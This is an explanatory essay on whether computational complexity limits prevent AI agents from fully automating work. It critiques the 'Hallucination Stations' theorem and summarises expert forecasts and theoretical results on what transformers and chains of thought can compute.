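# Do complexity limits rule out the full automation of work by AI agents?

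## What does it mean to say that AI agents will fully automate work?

AI agents are computer programs, built around a language model, that carry out tasks in many steps with little or no human help. Researchers disagree about how much human work agents could ever take over. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) claim to prove mathematically that agents cannot correctly carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity. Landymore covered the paper for general readers in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, which included the quotation "There is no way they can be reliable." Yet agents' scores on real work have climbed quickly, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People make several different claims about automating work, and the proof and the scores conflict only if they bear on the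 same claim.

### Language models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a large neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Sikka and Sikka give the example of "walked", which splits into "walk" and "ed". Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one new token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the network on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes.

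Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer. The chain consists of intermediate tokens, such as the steps of a calculation, which the model can read as it continues. A longer chain takes more forward passes, so the model does more computation for the same question.

A model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, engineers run the model in a loop: the model writes an instruction such as "search for this phrase" or "run this program", ordinary software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure is called the scaffold. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a forecasting agent built by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the agent had started three subordinate agents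 and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7% and gave its reasons.

### Time complexity and the worst case

The proof draws on computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much computation it takes to solve problems. Time complexity is how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, usually written as *n*. Comparing every item on a list with every other item takes about *n*² steps. Listing every possible selection of those items takes 2ⁿ steps, because each item can be in or out. For 10 items, that is 100 steps against 1,024, but for 50 items it is 2,500 against roughly a quadrillion. A machine that does a billion steps a second would compare 50 items in a few millionths of a second but need 13 days to list the selections. Listing the selections of 100 items would take it about 40 trillion years.

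Results of this kind usually concern the worst case, meaning the hardest input of a given size. Someone looking for a name on an unsorted list may find it on the first line, but in the worst case has to read the whole list. So a worst-case result doesn't show how hard the typical input is, and it also depends on the exact task. By Sikka and Sikka's count, a firm would have to compare about 10¹⁷ routes to confirm by brute force that a delivery route through 20 cities is the shortest. The problem is far easier if the firm only needs a good route.

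### Reliability and time horizons

An agent's reliability is the probability that it completes a given kind of task correctly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, combines reliability and task length in a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds about four times in five at tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though the agent itself may need ten minutes or a day. Every time horizon therefore includes a failure rate, and the same agent will have a longer horizon at 50% than at 80%, and a much shorter one at 99%.

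### Task, project, occupation, all work

The most modest claim is that agents can do a *task*, a bounded piece of work with clear instructions. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached a goal of this kind by building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

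Completing a *project* requires choosing tasks, putting them in order and recognizing when the plan has failed, as well as doing the tasks themselves. OpenAI's target for March 2028, an automated researcher, would be automation at this level. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. But OpenAI says it would still work under human supervision, so even complete success would fall short of full automation in the sense of needing no human.

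An *occupation* includes many projects, along with exceptions, dealings with other people and duties missing from the job description. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) count an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. *All work* is fully automatable if every occupation, from tax adviser to surgeon, meets this standard.

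These claims are easy to confuse, and AI companies' figures on their own research show how much they differ. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses a scale of six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimates that more than 90% of its research work is at or above the fourth level, "AI collaborates". The share that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision is much smaller, although it rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Judging by the 26%, the occupation of AI researcher is changing very fast but still has people in it, whereas a reader who saw only the 90% might conclude that it has nearly gone.

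### What machines could do and what firms will use

Grace and colleagues told the researchers they surveyed to "think feasibility, not adoption." They defined a single task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, if it chose to. A date for feasibility therefore leaves out the time firms need to reorganise and any refusal by regulators or customers. They also asked respondents to leave aside work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

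Forecasts of adoption are much more modest. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that experts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, expect generative AI to assist 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. Both figures count hours in which AI assists workers, which falls far short of replacing them.

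Economists separate capability from employment even more sharply. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, the economists on average assigned a 14% probability to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI does years of research in days and can act with the independence of a chief executive. Even in that scenario, they expected 59.3% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2030, down from about 61.9%. Even if this forecast seems far too complacent, it shows that a person can take very capable machines seriously without predicting the end of employment.

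Definitions of full automation differ on whether they include physical work, and that difference alone could move a forecast by many years. A language-model agent acts through a computer and can in principle do whatever a remote worker does, but wiring a new house takes a robot. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey thought this was about 17 years away.

### Who expects what, and when

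The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of expert surveys. Since 2016, it has asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and separately when all occupations will be fully automatable. The table gives the years in which the combined answers reach a 50% chance. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and from Portfolio, and the 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues. The newest come from Portfolio's account of a round that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

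| Survey round | Machines better at every task | All occupations automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, or come close. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the cause. Respondents may have pictured physical labour when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may have predicted adoption despite the instructions. The questions about occupations also came after others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking through concrete cases may have made people more cautious. Answers also varied with the wording of a single question. In 2023, respondents who were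 asked to name a year for a given probability put machines that beat humans at every task 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put them 34 years away. Whether AI researchers appear to expect 2042 or 2098 therefore depends on which question they were asked.

The 2024 answers were also more than 18 months old at publication. The survey's organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

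The expert panel's figures are more recent. They come from an April and May 2026 round reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which uses a narrower and more exact definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The system must be commercially available. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected this in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, said 2047. Because the experts' date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, the year by which they would give it an even chance without that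 condition is later, probably between 2050 and the panel's 75% mark of 2065.

Strictly, these are predictions of what a panel will one day say, not probabilities of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report on the panel after readers objected to how it handled that difference.

Respondents in the same round also forecast METR's time horizons. The median expert expected an agent to reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, the three groups expected between 3 and 3.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

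People who run AI companies expect AGI sooner. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that it could come within two to three years, down from the five to ten he gave in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that AGI will not arrive this decade. He endorses the definition Hassabis gave in January 2026, which requires every human cognitive ability, including the ability to devise a new theory of physics as Einstein did, as well as physical skill. Very few jobs require all of that, so Marcus could be right about AGI in this sense even if agents took over most office work.

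*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites tentative extrapolations according to which AI will carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, close to OpenAI's own target. These extrapolations cover only projects in one field, which involves little physical labour.

The slower dates may be too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions an old pattern in which forecasters place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. The 2024 survey (18 years ahead) and the 2026 panel (24) fit this pattern, but the 2016 and 2022 surveys do not, and the evidence for the pattern is thin. The recent record is more telling. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and experts had predicted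 too little progress and company leaders slightly too much. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, at least for the kinds of work that agents already do.

### Which claims a limit on reliability would touch

If agents built on language models have a ceiling on their reliability at complex work, claims about automating tasks would mostly still hold. An 80% time horizon already allows for one failure in five, and a user who can recognise a bad result can discard it and try again. A ceiling matters more for projects, because later steps build on earlier mistakes unless somebody catches them. OpenAI's supervised researcher has people to catch mistakes, so a ceiling would make it more expensive to run but wouldn't rule it out. Full automation of an occupation, or of all work, leaves nobody to catch mistakes, so a ceiling could rule it out.

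The definitions differ in how much failure they tolerate. The AI Impacts wording, "every task", allows no exceptions, so it can never be met if there is even one kind of task that people will always do better. The expert panel's definition of AGI allows failure at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports on a survey from 2019, makes a similar allowance and uses a lower standard of comparison, the median person paid to do the task.

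All of these definitions compare machines with human workers, who also make mistakes. Human dispatchers don't find the provably shortest route through a thousand towns, so an agent could automate their job without finding it either. A theorem about what agents cannot compute therefore rules out full automation only where people can do the same work better, and showing that they can requires evidence about people as well as machines.

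## Does the published proof against AI agents hold?

Varin Sikka of Stanford University and Vishal Sikka, founder of Vianai Systems, posted the six-page paper *Hallucination Stations* in July 2025 and planned to submit it to AAAI-26, a large AI conference. They claim a limit on AI agents' ability both to do tasks and to check somebody else's work. Their proof compares the number of operations a model performs with the number a task requires.

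### The argument

The network represents each token as a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is a constant of the model's design. Its attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, compares every token with every other. A text of *N* tokens has about *N*² pairs, and each comparison takes about *d* multiplications, so Sikka and Sikka put the model's work at O(*N*²·*d*). The O notation describes how the work grows, ignoring constant factors, so a prompt twice as long takes about four times the work.

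The amount of computation doesn't depend on what the prompt is about. Sikka and Sikka ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 17-token prompts and counted 109,243,372,873 operations every time, whether the prompt asked for an explanation of renewable energy or posed a small algebra puzzle.

From this they infer, in what they call an intuition, that a model that performs only *N*²·*d* operations cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more. One of their examples is listing every string of *k* tokens that can be formed from a set of *n* tokens. There are *n*ᵏ such strings, so for large *n* and *k*, listing them takes far more than *N*²·*d* operations. They add that the model must also fail at variants of the task, such as working out how many strings there are.

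Another example is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices computes *n*² entries, each a sum of *n* products, so it takes *n*³ multiplications. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model will fail once the dimensions of the matrices exceed the size of its vocabulary, which is the number of different tokens it can use. They argue that agents have the same limit, since a user can give an agent any such task.

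In Theorem 1, Sikka and Sikka generalise their examples. They state that if a prompt of length *N* includes a computational task "of complexity O(*n*³) or higher", where *n* is smaller than *N*, then a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response." The proof is one paragraph long and relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. By that theorem, a machine can solve strictly more problems when it has more computing time, so it can solve some problems in *n*³ steps but not in *n*². Sikka and Sikka infer that models will get every task above *N*²·*d* wrong, including those in their examples. A corollary extends the limit to agents that check other agents' work.

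### What Vishal Sikka conceded

Wired made the paper widely known in January 2026. Vishal Sikka told the magazine that there was no way agents could be reliable, the remark that Landymore's article repeated. But he also conceded that components built around a language model can overcome the limit. Sikka and Sikka make a similar concession near the end of the paper, where they write that "multiple LLMs working together can obviously achieve higher abilities" and list ways of constraining or supplementing models, including Vianai's own work.

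This concession greatly weakens the case against agents. An agent is a language model with components built around it. If several models working together can do more than one, it is hard to see why one model could not also do more when a scaffold calls it several hundred times. Theorem 1 therefore needs a separate argument to justify the words "or an LLM-based agent". The paper's only argument is that any task for a model can also be a task for an agent. That is true, but the agent can also use its other components and repeated calls to the model to do the task.

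The replies have come mostly from programmers, commentators and companies rather than complexity theorists. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* accepts that the theorem holds for an unaided forward pass and objects only to extending it to agents, which write programs and call solvers. Amit Zavery of the software company ServiceNow made a similar argument, according to Briefly's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*, which summarises an article in The Register. He said that ServiceNow's agents rely less on a language model than those in the paper, so the conclusions don't apply to them. ServiceNow has a commercial interest in this claim, and relying less on a model does not by itself make a product reliable. But the difference in design is relevant because the proof counts only the model's operations.

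Vishal Sikka has since spoken more about caution than impossibility. In a session that Business Today's *AI Is Just A Tool, Not A Friend* (2026) covered in February, he called AI a powerful tool that demands human judgment and warned against relying blindly on its output. One can agree with him on this and still think the theorem fails. Web Directions' assessment of the theorem is too generous, because the proof has gaps even for a model without tools.

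### One token is not a whole answer

The quantity *N*²·*d* measures the computation in one forward pass, which produces one token. On the programmers' forum Lobsters, a commenter called hwayne compared Sikka and Sikka's argument to saying that a processor can't sort a list because it does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. The processor sorts the list by running for many cycles, and a model can likewise write many tokens.

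Even a short reply of 500 tokens to a 17-token prompt takes the small Llama model about 3.3 × 10¹² operations, 30 times as many as Sikka and Sikka counted. This assumes that the program stores and reuses the results for earlier tokens, as such programs normally do. In their own first example, a model that lists strings runs once for every token of the list, so its total work grows with the length of the list.

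Sikka and Sikka say that "intuitively" they don't believe the extra tokens in a long chain of thought close the gap. *LLMs and computation complexity*, a forum post that also starts from the fixed amount of computation per token, says that a model can solve harder classes of problem when it shows its work, but that running an algorithm one token at a time is terribly inefficient. How much the extra tokens help is a question for the theory of transformers, the type of network behind these models. Assessing Theorem 1 only requires knowing that the limit on computation for one token doesn't apply to the whole answer.

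### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

Hartmanis and Stearns's result is sound, but it implies little about any particular job because its proof relies on a problem constructed to be hard. The input is the code of a computer program, and the task is to work out what that program would answer if it were given its own code, then give the opposite answer. A machine with enough time can run the program and reverse its answer. But no program with a sufficiently smaller time limit can solve the problem for every input, because when given its own code, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer.

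For every time limit, there are problems that no machine can solve within it, but this doesn't show that planning a delivery route or reconciling accounts is one of them. That would take a separate proof that every possible method for the job is too slow, and such proofs are very hard to find. The running time of one known method isn't enough, because a faster method may exist. The naive method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps, but Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that about *n*^2.81 are enough, and later algorithms need even fewer. Sikka and Sikka call the *n*³ method naive, but then refer to "countless other tasks" whose *minimum* complexity is cubic or higher, as though *n*³ were also the minimum for matrix multiplication.

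The theorem also concerns growth as inputs lengthen without limit, but any given model can read only a fixed amount. Sikka and Sikka mention models that read a million tokens. Up to a fixed length, growth rates alone can't show that a task is too hard for a model, because a method whose running time grows quickly may still need little computation at every length that occurs. Showing that a task is too hard would require actual numbers, which the proof doesn't include.

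The theorem is also not specific to language models. It applies equally to a laptop running for a day and a data centre running for a year.

### The matrices fit inside the limit

Theorem 1 requires only that *n* be smaller than *N*, but the proof works only if *n*³ is larger than *N*²·*d*.

By Sikka and Sikka's own count, the model has more than enough operations for their example of matrix multiplication. Two matrices of 100 rows and 100 columns contain 20,000 numbers in total, so a prompt that includes them has at least 20,000 tokens if each number takes at least one. The textbook method needs *n*³, or one million, multiplications. *N*² is at least 400 million, and multiplying by *d* makes it a few thousand times larger. The same is true for larger matrices, because two *n*-by-*n* matrices take at least 2*n*² tokens, so *N*² is at least 4*n*⁴, which is more than *n*³ for every *n*.

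The condition about vocabulary size doesn't make the proof hold. With a fairly typical vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two matrices with that many rows and columns would contain 20 billion numbers in total. Neither a model that reads a million tokens nor a human clerk could take in even one ten-thousandth of the problem.

Web Directions quotes a version of the theorem that differs from the July 2025 text, with a task of complexity *N*³ and the condition that *d* is smaller than *N*. This version is better, because *N*³ exceeds *N*²·*d* whenever *N* exceeds *d*. But the matrix example still falls within the limit, because the computation it requires grows only as *N* to the power 1.5, where *N* is the length of the prompt.

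The theorem would have some force for a task that really requires comparing every three items on a long list. With 100,000 items and a *d* of 16,384, the task would take about 10¹⁵ steps, while one pass performs 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. But it is easy to mistake an ordinary task for one of these. For example, an accountant who wants to know which three of 100,000 invoices add up to a certain payment doesn't have to try every triple. The accountant can sort the invoices by amount and then, for each invoice, search for the other two by moving inward from both ends of the list, dropping the largest candidate if the sum is too large and the smallest if it is too small. That takes about *n*² steps, or 10¹⁰, which is well within the limit.

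### Counting strings and listing them

Sikka and Sikka treat "list every string of length *k*" and "how many strings of length *k* are there?" as variants of one task that a model fails at for the same reason. But the second question only requires calculating a power. With 10 tokens and a length of 20, the answer is 10²⁰, or a one followed by 20 zeros. A small change in a request can enormously change the amount of work, which matters when judging a job's difficulty from its description.

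Listing the strings, however, is impractical. A computer that printed a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. No person or machine of any design could do much better, because the answer itself is so long. This limit applies equally to humans and machines, so it can't show that work will stay with humans. An agent could still do as much as any programmer by writing a few lines of correct code that would list the strings given enough time.

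### Twenty cities

The paper's most realistic example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a number of cities. In their corollary about checking, Sikka and Sikka argue that an agent could confirm that a route is the shortest only by comparing it with all the others. There are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible round trips through *n* cities, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 cities, which they round to 10¹⁷. Comparing 6 × 10¹⁶ routes at a billion per second would take almost two years.

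Finding the exact answer doesn't require comparing every route, though. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published an algorithm that avoids most of the work. Suppose a van has left its depot, visited Bonn and Cologne in some order, and is now in Trier. The rest of the trip is the same whichever city came first, so only the shorter beginning can be part of the shortest route. The algorithm keeps that one and discards the other, along with every full route that begins with it. It does this for each set of cities and each possible last city, starting with small sets and adding one city at a time.

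There are 2²⁰ subsets of the 20 cities, with at most 20 choices for the last city and at most 20 for the next, so the method takes at most 400 × 1,048,576 steps, or about 4 × 10⁸. An ordinary computer can do that in seconds, and the route it returns is certain to be the shortest.

Sikka and Sikka measured 1.1 × 10¹¹ operations for a single 17-token prompt, about 260 times as many as the algorithm needs. A prompt listing all 190 distances between the cities would be at least 11 times as long, and the model would perform correspondingly more operations on it.

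That measurement is also far larger than *N*²·*d*. In a much bigger Llama model, the one in If Anyone Builds It's *A Full Description of an LLM*, *d* is 16,384. Even with that value, 17²·*d* is less than 5 million, while the small model performed 109 billion operations. The gap arises because most of the work on a short prompt is multiplying by the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Llama-3.2-3B has about 3.2 billion of them. One multiplication and one addition per weight, for each of 17 tokens, gives 109 billion almost exactly. Sikka and Sikka mention another term in the operation count, *N*·*d*², but drop it on the assumption that prompts are long, even though it accounts for nearly all the operations on their own test prompts.

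### Why enough operations are not enough

None of this shows that a language model can find the shortest route in a single pass. Having enough operations is necessary but not sufficient, because they can't be reassigned to suit the problem. A programmer with 10¹¹ operations can decide what each one does, but a forward pass always carries out the same multiplications in the same order, with weights trained to predict text of every kind, not to solve routing problems.

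Memory is also a problem. Even a careful version of Held and Karp's algorithm computes about 5 million intermediate path lengths. For a prompt of 190 tokens, the bigger Llama has about 3.1 million numbers at each layer, or stage, of the network, and it also needs them for everything else it keeps track of. Clever bookkeeping might make the algorithm fit, but there's no reason to expect the model to learn such bookkeeping from training on text.

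A network can fail at much easier tasks than this. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single transformer layer cannot reliably combine two lookups, such as finding a person's grandparent in a family tree, if the tree is large enough. The failure comes from limits on how information can move through the network, since a two-step task can't run short of operations. A proof that only counts operations will miss limits of this kind.

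An agent can plan the trip more easily by writing Held and Karp's algorithm as a short program, running it and reading the answer. The model then only has to write well-known code correctly, which is far easier than carrying out 4 × 10⁸ steps itself.

### Hard cases and ordinary jobs

Held and Karp's algorithm does become impractical as the number of cities grows. At 60 cities it would need about 4 × 10²¹ steps, and most computer scientists believe that every exact method must become very slow on the worst inputs. Sikka and Sikka name several other practical problems of this type: packing goods into bins, scheduling airline crews, and checking that hardware or software can never reach a faulty state. But warehouses already pack goods and airlines already schedule crews, so worst-case hardness does not make these jobs impossible.

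One reason they can operate is that real inputs are seldom the worst ones. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues used a program called Concorde to prove that a tour through 85,900 points, taken from the layout of a computer chip, was the shortest possible. The number of tours through that many points has more than 380,000 digits. The calculation took over 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines, but the size of the problem alone would have made it seem infeasible.

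Most firms also don't need the best answer. Finding the smallest number of bins that will hold a set of items is hard in the worst case, but any warehouse worker could sort the items from largest to smallest and put each in the first bin that has room. Mathematicians have proved that this method never uses more than about 22% more bins than the minimum, plus one bin.

Some work comes closer to the worst case. A hacker or fraudster who chooses the input may pick hard cases on purpose. In safety checks on software, an answer that is right for nearly all states of the system may not be good enough. But people who do this work already depend on specialised programs, and those programs have the same limits whether an engineer or an agent runs them.

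### A correct answer can count as a hallucination

When Sikka and Sikka write that a model "will unavoidably hallucinate", they use the word more broadly than most people would. They count false answers as hallucinations, but also any response that "may accidentally be correct, even though it carried out the task incorrectly".

By Sikka and Sikka's definition, an agent could be 99% reliable and still hallucinate on every attempt. Suppose a model looks for the shortest route through 20 cities using a rule of thumb that works 99 times out of 100. Because the model never rules out the alternatives, all 100 answers are hallucinations by this definition, including the 99 correct ones.

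Their usage has some merit, since a result that nobody has derived properly may deserve less trust, especially if the user can't tell the hundredth case from the other 99. But the theorem concerns how a model arrives at its answers, while Vishal Sikka's remark to Wired was about whether agents can be relied on. Connecting the two would require a probability of error, which the proof never gives.

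### The version that survives

A narrower claim does hold. A model that has no tools and must answer within a fixed number of tokens can perform at most a certain number of operations, *X*. If every method of solving some problem needs more than *X* operations on at least some inputs of a given size, the model must get at least one input of that size wrong. Otherwise, the model would itself be a method that solves the problem for every input of that size in at most *X* operations. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that such problems exist for any *X*, provided the inputs can be long enough.

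Sikka and Sikka come close to this when they propose a prompt that instructs a model to perform more operations than it has available. For example, the prompt could ask the model to apply a hash function, a standard way of scrambling data, to a password a billion times in a row. That takes over a trillion operations, and no shortcut is known. The small Llama model can't do this in one forward pass, so if it had to reply at once, it could only guess. This supports their advice to take "extreme care" where accuracy matters, because nobody should trust the result of a very long calculation that a model appears to have done in a single forward pass.

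However, a laptop finishes the same job in a few minutes, and an agent with access to the laptop can use the laptop's operations as well as the model's. The agent is then limited by the computers it can use, and human employees with the same computers have the same limit.

The agent does have to notice that a question calls for a program, write the right one and interpret its output. A language model makes each of those decisions with a limited amount of computation. Sikka and Sikka give no argument that these decisions are too hard for it. A theorem showing that they are would be a far more serious obstacle to automation than the theorem they published.

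## What can transformers compute, according to theory?

Theorists have proved stronger results about transformers than counting operations can give. Some limit how many dependent steps a network can carry out before it produces a token, and others limit how much information it can move from one part of a text to another. The Sikka theorem does not cover the small decisions an agent makes constantly, such as whether a question calls for a program, but these limits could affect them.

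### Steps that have to wait for one another

A transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once, layer by layer. A step that depends on an earlier result must happen in a later layer, so one forward pass may have too few layers for a long chain of dependent steps, however many operations it performs.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this observation into a theorem in 2023. They compared transformers with threshold circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. They proved that threshold circuits of constant depth can reproduce whatever a transformer computes in one forward pass, so a longer input may need more gates but not a deeper circuit. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰. The theorem assumes that the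 precision of the network's numbers, in bits, grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. For a million tokens, that allows some small multiple of 20 bits, which is roughly as many as real models use, or more.

Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups, and a list describes *n* shuffles of the cups, one after another. Where does the ball end up? A person would follow the shuffles one at a time. A circuit can do better by combining neighbours: shuffle 1 followed by shuffle 2 amounts to a single shuffle, and so does 3 followed by 4. Repeating this halves the list each time, so 1,000 shuffles take 10 rounds and a million take 20. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, and nobody knows a method for five cups that needs only a constant number. (For four cups there is one.)

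Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists, or in their terms that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. If they are right, no transformer can track the ball through arbitrarily long lists in one forward pass. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) relies on this belief for one of its results, but describes whether TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ as a fundamental open problem.

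The theorem matters less in practice for the cups than it may seem, because the larger of the two Llama models discussed above has 126 layers, enough for 20 rounds of combining even if each took several layers. A spreadsheet of 10,000 cells, where a simple rule computes each cell from two earlier ones, can be much harder. The last cell may depend on a chain of thousands of others, and nobody knows a general way to shorten such chains. A model that had to give the last cell's value immediately would very probably fail.

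### Why one layer cannot find a grandparent

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, by Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou, uses communication complexity to derive its result about family trees. Communication complexity is the study of how many bits separate parties must exchange to solve a problem together, no matter how much each can compute alone.

Suppose a text lists everyone's parent and ends by asking for the parent of Anna's parent. The network has to produce the answer at the end of the text, where its attention mechanism can search the list for Anna's entry and find that her parent is Ben. It can't search for Ben's entry in the same layer, because the name "Ben" is only available once the layer has finished. To answer after one layer, the network would have to retrieve everyone's parent at once, since any of them could be the one needed. For 20,000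 people that takes about 286,000 bits, because identifying one person among 20,000 takes a little over 14 bits. A layer of the bigger Llama model passes on 16,384 numbers per token, which is only about 262,000 bits if each number has 16 bits.

The argument does not depend on any unproved conjecture, but it applies only to a single layer. A second layer could look up Ben. In 2025, Lijie Chen, Peng and Hongxun Wu extended the argument to networks with any fixed number of layers. They proved that as inputs grow longer, a network with *L* layers can perform *L* lookups in a row only if its layers also become much wider. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou also argue that transformers are unlikely to solve large instances of several mathematical tasks, but that argument depends on unproved conjectures.

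### What a chain of thought adds

A model that writes down its intermediate results can avoid these limits. It can note the ball's position after each shuffle, or write "Anna's parent is Ben" and then look up Ben. Each token it writes is fed into another forward pass, so the depth of the calculation grows with the number of tokens written.

To measure how much this helps, theorists compare transformers with Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer: a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. TIME(*r*) is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *r* steps, and CoT(*r*) is the class that some transformer can solve with about *r* reasoning tokens. For inputs of length *n*, and *r* at least as large as *n*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, up to logarithmic factors,

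TIME(*r*) ⊆ CoT(*r*) ⊆ TIME(*r*² + *n*²).

The symbol ⊆ means that the class on the right includes every problem in the class on the left. So if a Turing machine can solve a problem in *r* steps, some transformer can solve it with about *r* reasoning tokens. And if a transformer can solve a problem with *r* reasoning tokens, a Turing machine can solve it in about *r*² + *n*² steps.

The proof of the first half constructs a transformer that writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol written, the direction of movement and the machine's new state. To write the next token, the transformer needs the symbol now under the head. It uses attention, which is well suited to such lookups, to find the last time the head was on that tape cell. The squaring in the second half also comes from attention, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

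For a task that takes *n*³ steps, the two bounds are far apart. When *n* = 10,000, some transformer could do the task with about a trillion (10¹²) reasoning tokens, and if no faster method exists, no transformer could do it with fewer than about a million. (Both figures ignore constants and logarithms.) Where the true number falls in that range matters enormously in practice, but it is finite either way, whereas according to the Sikka theorem a model must fail at such a task.

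These results describe an idealised transformer. Its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and the chain of thought. It also splits its attention evenly among the tokens with the highest score, whereas a real model gives every token some weight.

### More tokens always help with something

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that the benefit of longer chains never runs out. For any reasonable *r* that is at least *n*, and any ε above zero, transformers can solve strictly more problems with *r*^(1+ε) reasoning tokens than with *r*. For instance, they can solve more problems with *n*^2.02 tokens than with *n*².

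Their proof first applies the two inclusions several times, together with the time hierarchy theorem, to show that *r*⁹ tokens solve more problems than *r*. To narrow this gap, they suppose that going from *r* to *r*^(1+ε) tokens gains nothing, and look for a contradiction. They take any problem that a transformer can solve with *r*^(1+2ε) tokens and add meaningless filler to every input. Relative to the longer input, this number of tokens is only *r*^(1+ε), so by the supposition *r* tokens are enough for the padded problem. A transformer can write the filler itself at the start of its chain, so it can solve the original problem with *r*^(1+ε) tokens and, by the supposition again, with *r*. An increase twice as large therefore gains nothing either. Each repetition of the argument doubles the increase, so with ε = 0.01, ten rounds take the exponent past 9, which contradicts the first result.

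This is the time hierarchy theorem that Sikka and Sikka relied on. Applied to chains of thought, it implies that no fixed budget is enough to solve every problem and that a larger budget always makes more problems solvable. As before, it doesn't show which everyday tasks need slightly more than a given budget.

### How many tokens particular problems need

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) finds minimum chain lengths for three problems. The first is to decide whether a list of zeros and ones has more ones than zeros. The second is to decide whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last number in the list, make a multiple of a given number. The third is to decide whether a list of one-way connections contains a route from one point to another. For all three, the number of reasoning tokens has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the list.

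The proof uses a simplified model of how information flows through a transformer. In this model, for any point in the text, the network can use only two things from before that point to produce the next token. These are a summary with a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of individual tokens that it looks up. Tomlinson and colleagues construct pairs of inputs that have different correct answers but give the network identical information at every step of a short chain. The network therefore writes the same chain and the same answer for both inputs, and the answer is wrong for at least one of them.

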